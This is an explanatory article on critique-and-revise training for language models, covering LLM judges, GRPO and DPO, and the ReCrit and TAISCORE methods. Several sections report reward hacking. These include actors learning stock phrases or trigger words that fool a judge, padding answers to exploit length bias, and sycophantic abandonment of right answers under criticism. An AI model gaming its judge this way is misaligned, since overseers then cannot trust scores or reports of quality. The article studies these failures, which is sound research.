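# Critique-and-revise training on open-ended tasks: judges, sources of feedback and long chains of critics

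## What critique-and-revise training is and what it needs

Critique-and-revise training is a family of methods for improving language models. A model answers a request, receives a written criticism of its answer and writes a new version. Training then adjusts a model based on how good the new version is. The methods work best on closed tasks, such as arithmetic or programming, where an answer key, a test or a rule separates right answers from wrong ones. Open-ended tasks, such as writing essays and research reports or building websites, have many acceptable results and no answer key, so someone or something has to decide whether a revision is an improvement before training can use it.

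### The loop

The *actor*, which some papers call the policy, is the model that writes the first answer and later revises it. The *critic* is the person or model that writes the critique. The *judge* gives an answer, revision or critique a score or verdict, and may be a human rater, a short program or another language model. One model can fill several of these roles. In older work on reinforcement learning, "critic" means a network that predicts future reward as a number, whereas the critics here write text.

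Suppose a user wants advice on asking for a pay rise. The actor writes: "Prepare well, stay confident and explain why you deserve more. Most managers respect people who know their worth." The critic objects that the advice is too general to act on because it doesn't say what evidence to bring or what to do after a refusal. The actor revises: "Before the meeting, write down two or three results from the past year and look up what similar jobs pay. Name a figure. If the answer is no, ask what would change it and agree on a date to talk again." A judge might score the first version 5 out of 10 and the revision 8.

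Most readers would probably agree with that judge, but there is no answer key to check the verdict against. The scores also don't show whether the critique caused the gain, because a capable actor might have added the same details if someone had just asked it to try again.

### What training can change

Training on this loop can aim to improve the actor's first answer. The procedure drops the critique and teaches the actor to produce something like the revised paragraph straight away, so users get the better advice without a critic.

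Critique-and-revise training can also teach the actor to respond well to criticism. The actor sees the request, its first answer and the critique, and learns to write a good revision or to leave a sound answer alone when the critique is mistaken.

Critique-and-revise training can instead train the critic. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) held the actor fixed and rewarded a critic on mathematics problems, using the known answers to check the actor's work before and after revision. When rewards were based only on the actor's results, some critics discouraged changes and left errors uncorrected, while others pushed for changes and made correct answers wrong. The researchers got better results by first training the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, then rewarding it for helpful advice.

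Some methods combine these aims. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) alternate between training the critic and training the actor to give better first answers.

### From a score to a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. A lone score is hard to use, since 71 points may be excellent for one request and poor for another. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, solves this by drawing several outputs for the same prompt and comparing them with each other. Each output receives an *advantage*:

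advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four drafts of the pay-rise advice score 63, 69, 71 and 77 out of 100, their mean is 70 and their standard deviation is 5, so their advantages are −1.4, −0.2, +0.2 and +1.4. Training makes the two drafts above the mean more probable and the two below it less probable, giving the most weight to the highest- and lowest-scoring drafts. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the convention used for the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four when averaging the squared deviations shrinks the largest advantages to about ±1.2 but doesn't change any signs.

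If a judge gives every draft ten points too many, the advantages under this formula don't change. Small random differences are a bigger problem. Scores of 69.3, 69.9, 70.1 and 70.7 give exactly the same advantages as the scores above, even though a spread of 1.4 points may be only noise in the judge. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this extra weight on groups with little variation. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, but the model then learns less from hard questions that it rarely gets right.

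*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers with a known preference. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference point. DPO needs no separate reward model, and a first draft and a better revision can serve as a training pair.

### How the method developed

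In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to find flaws in summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique was that the setting was a video game, and the revision added a mention of Minecraft. The main purpose was to help human raters. Raters who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than those working alone. When a human writer had planted a flaw, raters with critiques found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for raters without them.

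The evidence for revision was weaker. Only large models improved their summaries with the help of critiques. Even for these models, using a critique beat plain rewriting only when the model generated several critiques and chose the one it rated most helpful. Writing several plain rewrites and keeping the best seemed to be a better use of the same amount of compute.

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used revisions as training data in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They gave a model about 183,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised each answer against a written principle, picked at random from a list of 16, and then revised it. It repeated these two steps until it had revised each answer four times. The researchers then trained a fresh model to reproduce the revisions. A scoring model trained on human preferences rated successive revisions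 as less and less harmful. Yet the critiques often made inaccurate or overstated points, and large models did almost as well when they revised without critiques. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training on revisions than for the value of the critiques.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used no training and had one model answer, criticise and revise in a loop. This helped more on open-ended tasks than on closed ones. In dialogue, GPT-4's refined replies beat its first ones by 74.6% to 25.4% in preference comparisons, while its accuracy in mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, and gains rose above 5 points when an outside source could flag a wrong answer.

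Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced earlier successes to such outside help. Previous experiments had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. Under that procedure, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. When the correct answer wasn't used, one round of self-correction cut the score to 38.1%. GPT-4's score on school mathematics also fell, from 95.5% to 91.5%.

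The same researchers also looked at a writing task from *Self-Refine*, in which a model must include a long list of concepts in a text. When they made the instructions in the initial prompt clearer, the first answer scored 81.8, compared with 75.1 after self-correction. Part of the apparent benefit of revision had come from a poor initial prompt.

These were models from 2023. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the reasoning of a range of open-weight models and found that the models often corrected them within the same answer. This shows that models can sometimes correct themselves, although recovering from an inserted error is a narrower skill than judging one's own finished work.

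Researchers have moved towards critiques with outside support, such as the output of a running program or a retrieved document. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new critique-and-revise system uses an external signal, while work on unaided self-correction has become rare. They suggest that more reliable signals lead to larger gains, and rank proof checkers first, followed by program tests, learned judges and, last, a model's own confidence. They present this ranking as a pattern in the literature and have not measured it.

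### What an answer key supplies

An answer key is among the simplest external signals. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, describes a typical arrangement. The model writes its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and a rule checks it. For programming problems, a compiler checks the code.

A rule's verdict takes almost no compute, so training can apply it to every sample and every revision. The rule also judges every version of an answer by the same standard, however confident the wording. Comparing the verdicts before and after a revision shows whether it corrected an error or spoiled a right answer. The ReCrit method in the next section bases its reward directly on this change.

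*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking only the final answer against an answer key passes a lucky guess with invented reasoning as readily as a sound derivation. The check still establishes whether each version's final answer is right, and nothing comparable exists for open-ended work. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules for checkable mathematics and code, but a learned reward model, which predicts a score, for creative writing.

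### Three problems without a key

Human grading is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to grade answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their judges chose between two answers, scored a single answer, or graded with a reference solution. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

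The same study tested judges for a bias towards length by padding answers with restated list items. GPT-3.5 rated the padded answer higher in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this bias still differs between model families, so a remedy for one judge may fail on another. Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 accepted wrong mathematics answers in 14 of 20 trials on its own, but in only 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution.

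A *rubric*, a written list of criteria for scoring one answer, narrows the judge's task. For the pay-rise advice, the judge might check whether the text advises the reader to gather evidence, suggests naming a figure and covers a refusal. The judge marks each item and a formula combines the marks. This makes the score easier to inspect, but the judge must still decide whether the text meets each criterion, and qualities missing from the list don't add to the score.

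A judge needs to be more reliable for training than for occasional grading, because the actor gets many chances to discover what raises the score. *Reward hacking* means raising that score without raising the quality it was meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts neglecting unmeasured qualities as one form of it, alongside exploiting flaws in a learned reward or a test. An actor under the pay-rise rubric could learn to add a line about refusals to every piece of advice, even where it is irrelevant. Bai and colleagues saw something similar when they trained too long against their preference model. The actor began to put stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", into most of its replies to harmful prompts. Later sections report measurements of the problem with reasoning judges and with rubrics in medicine and science.

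The source of a critique matters more on an open-ended task, where the critic also influences what counts as a flaw, than on a closed task, where the answer key can be used to test the revision. Saunders and colleagues found that human critiques were helpful substantially more often than those from their best model, but unaided raters in the same study missed most of the planted flaws. Model critics are cheaper than human critics and can comment on every draft. However, a critic built from the same model as the actor may share its blind spots, and a judge built from that model may then approve the result.

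Training on a long chain of critiques needs a way to combine results across steps, whether an actor revises several times or one critic criticises another's work. In the *Self-Refine* experiments, the score for working required concepts into a text rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three revisions, with most of the gain in the first. When the task was to invent acronyms, one aspect of an answer could improve while another declined. Without an answer key to show whether each step made the answer right or wrong, every comparison adds the judge's own error, and it is unclear which critiques deserve the reward for a good final version.

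## ReCrit: rewarding the change from first answer to revised answer

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed *ReCrit*, a reinforcement learning method that rewards an actor for how the correctness of its answer changes after criticism. They developed it for scientific questions with an answer key, so a judge can mark both the first and revised answers as right or wrong.

A reward based only on the revised answer ignores whether the first answer was right. It scores an actor that fixed an error the same as one that was right from the start, and it scores an actor that was wrong both times the same as one that abandoned a right answer under pressure. This last case is degradation, which Xu and colleagues call sycophancy. It can outweigh the benefits of criticism even in a large model. On a set of biomedical questions, criticism led Qwen3-max to correct a wrong answer on 4.65% of the questions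 and abandon a right one on 6.98%, so its accuracy fell from 51.16% to 48.84%.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, which rewarded the change between answers before ReCrit did. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed its own answers to mathematics problems and changed 4.6% from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer improved both answers but not the difference between them, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. SCoRe adds a bonus proportional to the second score minus the first, which is positive for a correction and negative for a degradation. After SCoRe training, the model changed 5.8% of answers from wrong to right and 1.4% from right to wrong. Revising raised its accuracy by 4.4 percentage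 points, compared with 2.6 points without the bonus.

ReCrit replaces this single bonus with a separate weight for each of the four possible transitions.

### The four rewards

The actor answers a question, receives a short message drawn at random from a set of templates, and answers again. Opposing messages challenge the first answer, neutral ones ask the actor to check it, and supportive ones approve of it. A neutral message in the published examples reads: "Can you verify your reasoning? I want to make sure nothing was overlooked."

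The messages contain no information about the question. If they were all hostile, the actor could learn that criticism means "change the answer", and if they were all friendly, it could learn never to change. Mixing the tones makes both habits unreliable. The tone has no effect on the reward, which depends only on the two correctness labels:

| Transition | First answer | Revised answer | Reward |
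|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | wrong | right | +1.0 |
| Stays right | right | right | +0.6 |
| Degradation | right | wrong | −1.0 |
| Stays wrong | wrong | wrong | −0.1 |

Correction and degradation have the largest weights because they determine whether criticism helps or harms. An answer that stays right earns less than a correction, and one that stays wrong is penalised only slightly, since the question may be too hard for the model. The revision can change the reward by 1.1 points after a wrong first answer and by 1.6 points after a right one, so the weights favour caution about changing an answer that is probably right.

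These weights could also teach an actor to answer wrongly at first so that it can collect the reward for a correction. ReCrit limits this risk by directing most of the training signal at the revised answer. First-answer accuracy changed little, falling on average from 39.2% to 37.9% in the smaller of the two models tested and rising from 45.3% to 46.6% in the larger.

### A worked example

One published example asks how many peaks a cubane compound shows in carbon-13 NMR, a technique that gives a separate signal for each distinct type of carbon atom. The answer in the key is 5. Suppose the actor attempts this question four times and produces one transition of each kind:

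| First → revised answer | Transition | ReCrit reward | ReCrit advantage | Advantage with a final-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 5 | correction | +1.0 | +1.15 | +1 |
| 5 → 5 | stays right | +0.6 | +0.63 | +1 |
| 5 → 3 | degradation | −1.0 | −1.48 | −1 |
| 3 → 3 | stays wrong | −0.1 | −0.30 | −1 |

The ReCrit rewards have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.76, so the advantage for the correction is (1.0 − 0.125) ÷ 0.76, or about +1.15. A final-answer reward gives 1 for a right revised answer and 0 for a wrong one. It therefore gives the last two attempts the same negative advantage, although only one of them changed a right answer to a wrong one.

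The difference is larger when all four revised answers are right. A final-answer reward gives them all the same score, so the actor learns nothing from the group. ReCrit still scores corrected answers differently from those that were already right. Xu and colleagues found that rewards within groups varied considerably more under ReCrit, both early and late in training.

Comparing attempts in this way can also discourage keeping a correct answer. If three attempts correct an error and a fourth keeps a correct answer, the rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6. The fourth falls below the mean and gets an advantage of about −1.73, so training makes that response less probable.

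### Results

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B and tested them on 200 chemistry questions from ChemBench, biomedical questions from TRQA and multiple-choice earth science questions from EarthSE. The baselines were DPO, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked answers, GRPO with a reward for correct final answers, and Critique-GRPO, which adds critiques and revisions to GRPO.

The table gives averages over the three tests, in per cent of questions. All columns except the last are for the 9B model.

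| Method | First answer right | Corrected | Spoiled | Right after criticism | Right after criticism (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 45.40 | 38.15 |
| SFT | 46.4 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 47.09 | 39.09 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 47.59 | 40.36 |
| GRPO | 47.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 47.41 | 40.54 |
| Critique-GRPO | 46.6 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 48.93 | 41.71 |
| ReCrit | 46.6 | 13.5 | 4.6 | 55.59 | 51.49 |

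ReCrit's advantage comes almost entirely from the revision. GRPO produced the best first answers in the 9B model, but revising them after criticism raised accuracy by only about 0.1 points, compared with 9 points for ReCrit. The tests are small, and the results table gives no margins of error. On ChemBench, ReCrit's lead over Critique-GRPO with the 9B model is 14 questions. However, ReCrit came first in all six combinations of model and test.

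*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison. It generates several first answers to a question and revises them only if all of them are wrong. It then trains the actor on the first answers and a selection of the revisions, choosing correct revisions first. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because the actor never revises a right answer during this training, it gets no practice in keeping one. Zhang and colleagues also aimed to use revisions to improve the first answer, and they measured success on single answers. The ReCrit comparison instead measures accuracy after a template message, which is much closer to what ReCrit trains.

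### Which parts of the method matter

Xu and colleagues added the parts of ReCrit to the 9B model one at a time. A final-answer reward alone left accuracy after criticism almost unchanged, at 45.03%. Replacing it with a reward for transitions raised accuracy to 50.12%, the largest single gain. Adjusting the four weights raised accuracy to 51.24% and cut degradation from 3.33% to 2.17% of questions. Putting more weight on the revised answer raised accuracy to 53.00% and cut degradation to 1.68%.

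Raising the penalty for staying wrong from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections from 3.48% to 5.09% of questions. At 0.4, however, corrections fell sharply and degradation rose. The expected rewards help explain the extra degradation. Suppose a question has four options and an actor that changes its answer picks one of the other three at random. Changing the answer then increases the expected reward if the first answer's chance of being right is below about 17% with no penalty, 19% with a penalty of 0.1, and 23% with a penalty of 0.4. A larger penalty therefore encourages the actor to change more answers, including some that were right. This calculation doesn't explain why corrections fell as well.

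The last part, the finalization module, is a separate language model of the same size as the actor. It reads the question and the actor's candidate answers, reasons briefly and gives one final option. Its stated purpose is to put answers into a consistent format, but the results suggest it also changes some of the system's answers. It raised corrections from 8.11% to 13.54% of questions and degradation from 1.68% to 4.58%. Accuracy rose from 53.00% to 55.59% because the extra corrections outnumbered the extra degradations.

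The untrained 9B model changed about 6% of its right first answers to wrong ones. The rate was about 4% for ReCrit without the module and about 10% for the full system. The full system is more accurate, but its higher rate bears on the claim that ReCrit teaches a model to defend right answers. The version without the module is a fairer comparison with the baselines, whose published set-ups include no such extra model. It still beats Critique-GRPO, 53.00% to 48.93%.

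To save time, ReCrit sends each first answer on to the criticism stage as soon as it is ready. Once 75% of a batch has been through both stages, ReCrit copies each remaining first answer as the revised one instead of waiting. Together these changes cut the time per training step from 231 seconds with GRPO to 191 seconds. The copied answers count as staying right or staying wrong, so some rewards are based on revisions that the actor never wrote. With the cut-off lowered to 60%, accuracy fell to 53.59%.

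### What the result depends on

ReCrit needs reliable correctness labels, so Xu and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions, but even these answer keys have limits. The TRQA questions come from *OriGene*, a project on finding targets for new drugs, which describes them as expert-level. To build *EarthSE*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write questions and answers from research papers, then used rules and language models to remove faulty ones, so part of that answer key was written by a model.

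Choosing the right option also doesn't show that the actor understood its mistake. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that test-takers can often answer multiple-choice chemistry questions by elimination, and gives an example from ChemBench. One of ReCrit's published earth science examples shows a similar problem. The actor first compares options A and B at length and chooses A. After the neutral message, it compares them again and chooses B, the right answer, without identifying an error in its earlier argument. It receives a reward of +1.0, the same as if it had found one.

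The template messages are a poor substitute for criticism from users, who give reasons, some of them wrong but persuasive. The content of a critique can make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues tested critiques on problems that their trained model kept failing. When told only that its solution was wrong, the model solved about 7% of these problems, compared with 55% when it received step-by-step critiques. ReCrit tests whether an actor can recheck its work when prompted, but not whether it can tell a sound objection from an unsound one.

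Reactions to a simple challenge also vary between models and wordings. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), Claude and GPT models kept at least 98% of their right answers to answerable questions when a user challenged them. A DeepSeek model kept only 57% to 69%, depending on the wording. A method that works on Qwen models with one set of templates may therefore behave differently with other models or templates.

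Finally, each ReCrit example contains only one message and one revision. Xu and colleagues leave open-ended tasks, richer human feedback and longer chains of criticism to future work, which they expect to require stronger judges and more complex ways of combining transitions. A later section discusses rewards over several rounds.

### What an imperfect judge would do to the reward

To use ReCrit on essays, researchers would have to turn a judge's opinion into right-or-wrong labels, for example by counting every essay above a certain score as "right". ReCrit needs two of these labels for each attempt, one for the first answer and one for the revision, and the judge would sometimes get them wrong.

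Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of answers, and an error on one version has no bearing on the other. An answer that really stayed right or stayed wrong will look like a transition if the judge makes exactly one error:

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

So 18% of unchanged cases would look like corrections or degradations. In the untrained 9B model, criticism changed the correctness of only about 5.5% of answers. Out of 100 questions, the judge would produce about 17 false transitions among the roughly 94.5 answers whose correctness didn't change. It would label both versions correctly in 81% of real transitions, which gives between 4 and 5 true ones, so nearly four out of five apparent transitions would be false.

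This ratio would improve during training as real transitions became more common. At the rates ReCrit reached before finalization, the same judge would produce about 16 false transitions for every 8 true ones. The signal is therefore weakest at the start of training, when the actor has the most to learn.

An error rate of 10% may be optimistic for a language model judge. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors made by automatic checkers and judges in *Checking the Checkers*. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same set rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the model made errors independently at those rates, it would produce about 35 false transitions per 100 questions.

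The reward is still useful when the judge makes random errors. With a judge that is wrong 10% of the time, the average reward would be +0.845 for a correction, +0.485 for staying right, −0.075 for staying wrong and −0.755 for a degradation. The order is the same as before, so training would still push in the right direction on average, but it would need more examples. In a group of four attempts, the chance that all eight verdicts are right is only 43%. A final-answer reward needs four verdicts, which are all right 66% of the time.

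Experiments with random errors are consistent with this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write programs while reversing 10% of the test results. The model's final score was 0.884 with accurate tests and 0.883 when each reversal applied to all attempts at a problem. It fell to 0.863 when results were reversed separately for each attempt, although this figure comes from only two runs. Separate errors can change the ranking within a group, and two independent verdicts per attempt would create more of them.

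### When errors are less independent

The figure of 17 false transitions assumes that the judge's errors on the two answers are independent. If the actor repeats its answer word for word, a consistent judge will make the same mistake twice, producing no false transition. A light edit probably has a similar effect. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share of unchanged cases that look like transitions falls from 18% to 9%. Independence is more plausible when the actor rewrites the whole text, as often happens in open-ended work.

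Some items are also hard for every judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel misjudged the same 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A judge that misreads an essay's topic would probably misread its revision too. Repeating the error reduces false transitions, but errors shared across judges limit the benefit of adding more judges, since the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones.

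Verdicts can also affect each other directly if the judge sees an earlier score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they told the judge that the text was a revision and gave an invented earlier score below the passing mark of 4. Seven of the eight then gave the same texts lower ratings on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by about 0.7 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. In ReCrit, such a judge would count some answers that stayed right as degradations and miss some real corrections.

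### Why bias is worse than noise

A judge may instead favour revised text. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) calls this refinement-aware bias and gives an example in which a judge scores a refined answer 7 on its own, but 8 when it also sees the original. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o tended to prefer whichever answer carried a recent date, and Gemini did so to a lesser extent. A label such as "revised version" might have a similar effect, though the experiment didn't test that wording.

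Suppose a judge labels every first answer correctly but accepts 20% of wrong revised answers when they open with a sentence such as "After careful re-examination, I have corrected my reasoning". An actor whose first and revised answers are both wrong gets −0.1 without this sentence. With it, the actor gets +1.0 one time in five and −0.1 otherwise, an average of +0.12, so training makes the sentence more common. If the actor then finds wording that the judge always accepts, replacing one wrong answer with another earns +1.0, more than the +0.6 for keeping a right answer. Changing a right answer to a wrong one also earns +0.6, so the penalty for degradation disappears.

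Random errors don't give the actor a habit to learn in this way. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by tampering with a checker for arithmetic problems in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Random errors mostly delayed learning. In another experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 0.6% of its answers were right at the end, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept its sound arithmetic and stopped improving at 64.3%.

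A low error rate at the start of training therefore offers little protection if the actor can learn to cause the errors. A bias that raises every revised score equally does less damage because it largely cancels out within a group. Bias is most harmful when it depends on something the actor controls, such as how much it rewrites or how confidently it describes its changes.

Hiding the labels and scoring each version in a separate session would remove some of these cues, but the text can still reveal that it is a revision. The judge may also favor the actor's style. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found that models revising their own work often made it more fluent without improving the quality they were supposed to improve, and that feedback from outside the model reduced this bias. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) tested for the problem in essays by comparing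 the judge's scores with human ratings over successive revisions, and treated a growing gap as reward hacking.

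## TAISCORE: crediting a critique for the revision it causes

ReCrit's template messages contain nothing about the answer they challenge, so the method can't teach a critic what to write. In August 2026, Kim and colleagues addressed that problem for creative writing and research reports by training a critic with TAISCORE (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score). A judge gives this score after reading a critique and the revision that followed it.

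Simpler rewards can credit the wrong critique. An actor may improve a draft without the critic's help, as with the pay-rise advice, and a reward for better revisions would then reinforce a critique that contributed nothing. A critic might also ask for a complete rewrite based on negotiation research. The request may be sound, but a small actor might respond by inventing a study. A reward for critiques that look good on their own would still reinforce that request.

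### Larger critics and larger revisers

Before training any models, Kim and colleagues tested how much the critic and the reviser each matter, using 1,000 examples from the benchmark WritingBench. They first replaced a small critic with a larger one while keeping the draft and the reviser fixed, then replaced a small reviser with a larger one while keeping the draft and the critique fixed. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B rated the critiques and how fully each revision implemented them, and WritingBench's evaluator scored the texts. The table shows the range of average changes on a 10-point scale.

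| Change | Rating of the critique | How fully the revision follows it | Gain in text quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic (5 comparisons) | +0.10 to +0.33 | −0.22 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.15 |
| Larger reviser (4 comparisons) | same critique | +1.00 to +1.76 | +0.31 to +0.56 |

Larger critics wrote critiques that the judge rated more highly, but the revisions were only slightly better. Larger revisers gained more from the same critique. Some of that gain probably didn't come from the critique, since a larger model may write a better text anyway, and this comparison includes no revisions made without a critique. The second column is therefore better evidence that a critique's usefulness depends on the reviser.

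In one example, a martial-arts story about calligraphy, an 8B critic (a model with 8 billion parameters) suggested local changes, such as adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger part, and the 8B reviser made most of them. A 32B critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending. The judge rated this critique higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the reviser adopted only isolated pieces of it, and the score for following the critique fell from 8.75 to 3.50. Kim and colleagues chose this and three similar cases because they fit the pattern, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

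### How the score works

The TAISCORE judge reads the prompt, the first draft, the critique and the revision. It then rates four things from 1 to 10:

- Validity: whether the critique is accurate, specific and actionable, and raises an important problem.
- Adherence: whether the revision follows the critique.
- Targeted improvement: whether the revision is better on the point that the critique raised.
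- Faithfulness: whether the critique and the revision still fit the original prompt.

The four ratings serve as a reasoning step before the judge gives a final score, a whole number from 1 to 10. Only this final score trains the critic, and it isn't an average of the ratings. The judge is instructed to give a low score when the revision improves for reasons unrelated to the critique.

That instruction requires the judge to decide whether the critique caused the improvement, but the judge never sees what the actor would have written without the critique. TAISCORE therefore relies on the judge to infer the cause from the texts it is given.

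### Training the critic and the actor

The critic learns through GRPO. It writes four critiques of the same draft, the actor revises the draft once for each critique, and training reinforces the critiques that score above the group's mean.

Comparing critiques of the same draft removes some of the undeserved credit. If the actor would improve the draft by a similar amount after any critique, that improvement raises all four scores and cancels out in the comparison. Chance differences between revisions remain, because each critique gets only one revision.

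The actor learns through DPO. The updated critic writes one critique for each prompt, and the actor revises its draft. Then gpt-oss-120B compares the two versions in random order without seeing the critique. When it prefers the revision, the two texts can become a training pair with this loss:

loss = −log σ(0.1 × Δ)

Δ = log[π(revision) ÷ π₀(revision)] − log[π(draft) ÷ π₀(draft)]

Here π is the probability that the actor gives a text, π₀ is that probability under a copy of the actor frozen before the update, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the actor shifts probability from the draft to the revision. The actor sees only the original prompt during this step, so the training improves its first answers.

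The full method, which Kim and colleagues call co-evolution, alternates these two steps for three rounds. Each round uses 2,000 prompts for the critic and 2,000 pairs for the actor, and the critic always trains against the latest actor. The single-stage versions train the critic once on 6,000 prompts and then the actor once on 6,000 pairs. The actor and critic both start as Qwen3-8B.

### Results after training

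The main comparison changes only the source of the critiques used for the actor's training pairs. One baseline uses gpt-oss-120B as a frozen critic. Another trains the critic with an outcome reward of 1 if the revision beats the draft, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. A third trains the critic using only the judge's rating of the critique as the reward. The scores below are for the actor's first answers, written without a critic. Higher is better in every column.

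| Source of critiques | WritingBench | HelloBench, open questions | HelloBench, creative text | Research reports, key points covered (%) | Research reports, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained actor) | 72.33 | 34.86 | 39.14 | 71.93 | 81.89 |
| Frozen 120B critic | 75.41 | 36.01 | 50.93 | 73.46 | 82.51 |
| Outcome reward | 75.63 | 35.35 | 45.14 | 74.37 | 82.38 |
| Critique-quality reward | 75.18 | 35.51 | 49.75 | 74.19 | 82.32 |
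| TAISCORE | 75.96 | 36.48 | 53.78 | 75.21 | 82.63 |
| TAISCORE with co-evolution | 76.72 | 39.84 | 54.62 | 76.14 | 83.15 |

TAISCORE beats the other single-stage methods in every column, but most of its gain on WritingBench doesn't depend on how it assigns credit, since the outcome reward accounts for 3.30 of the 3.63 points. TAISCORE's finer scale may explain part of the remaining difference. When the judge prefers all four revisions to the draft, the outcome reward gives every critique a 1 and GRPO gets no training signal from the group, whereas TAISCORE can still rank the critiques.

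Kim and colleagues generated three sets of answers from each trained actor. WritingBench scores varied by only about 0.1 points between sets, but scores on HelloBench's open questions varied by 2 to 3 points, more than the differences between the single-stage methods. These figures don't show how much retraining would change the results.

Human readers also preferred the TAISCORE actor. Three university students compared pairs of answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system wrote them, and the majority vote decided the result for each prompt. The TAISCORE actor beat the untrained actor 42 to 3, with 5 ties, and it beat the actor trained with the frozen 120B critic 35 to 7, with 7 ties. Co-evolution beat single-stage TAISCORE 36 to 5, with 8 ties. The last two comparisons each had one prompt without a majority. The students didn't compare TAISCORE with the outcome or critique-quality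 rewards, so the evidence for its advantage over those rewards comes only from model judges.

### Does the content of the critique matter?

Kim and colleagues tested this by giving the untrained actor different kinds of feedback on the same drafts. They scored every revision, including those that made the text worse. In the shuffled condition, each draft received a critique that the TAISCORE critic had written for a different draft.

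| Feedback | Gain on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| No critique, only a request to improve | +0.97 |
| The same general critique for every draft | +1.01 |
| Shuffled TAISCORE critique | +0.55 |
| Critique from the frozen 120B critic | +1.49 |
| Critique from the critique-quality critic | +1.90 |
| Critique from the outcome-reward critic | +2.11 |
| Matched TAISCORE critique | +2.78 |

The shuffled critiques have the same style and source as the matched ones but don't fit the drafts. They helped less than no critique, so the advantage of the matched critiques must come from their comments on the particular text. Even so, asking the actor to try again achieves about a third of the 2.78 points, and the frozen 120B critic adds only about half a point to that.

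The study doesn't include the same control for actor training, because none of its actors trained on revisions written without a critique. Such revisions also improve the average draft, and the judge could have selected the best of them, so it is unclear how much of the trained actor's 3.63-point gain depends on having a critic.

### Fitting the critic to the actor

Kim and colleagues tested whether a critic works best for the actor it trained with by training three copies of the same critic, each with a different actor. They then used each copy to train Qwen3-8B. The critic that had trained with Qwen3-8B raised the WritingBench score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the one that had trained with Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one that had trained with Llama-3.2-3B. The frozen 120B critic, which had no training for this task, raised it by 3.08 points. On this evidence, a critic trained with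 TAISCORE beats a much larger critic only when it has trained with the same actor it is later used to train.

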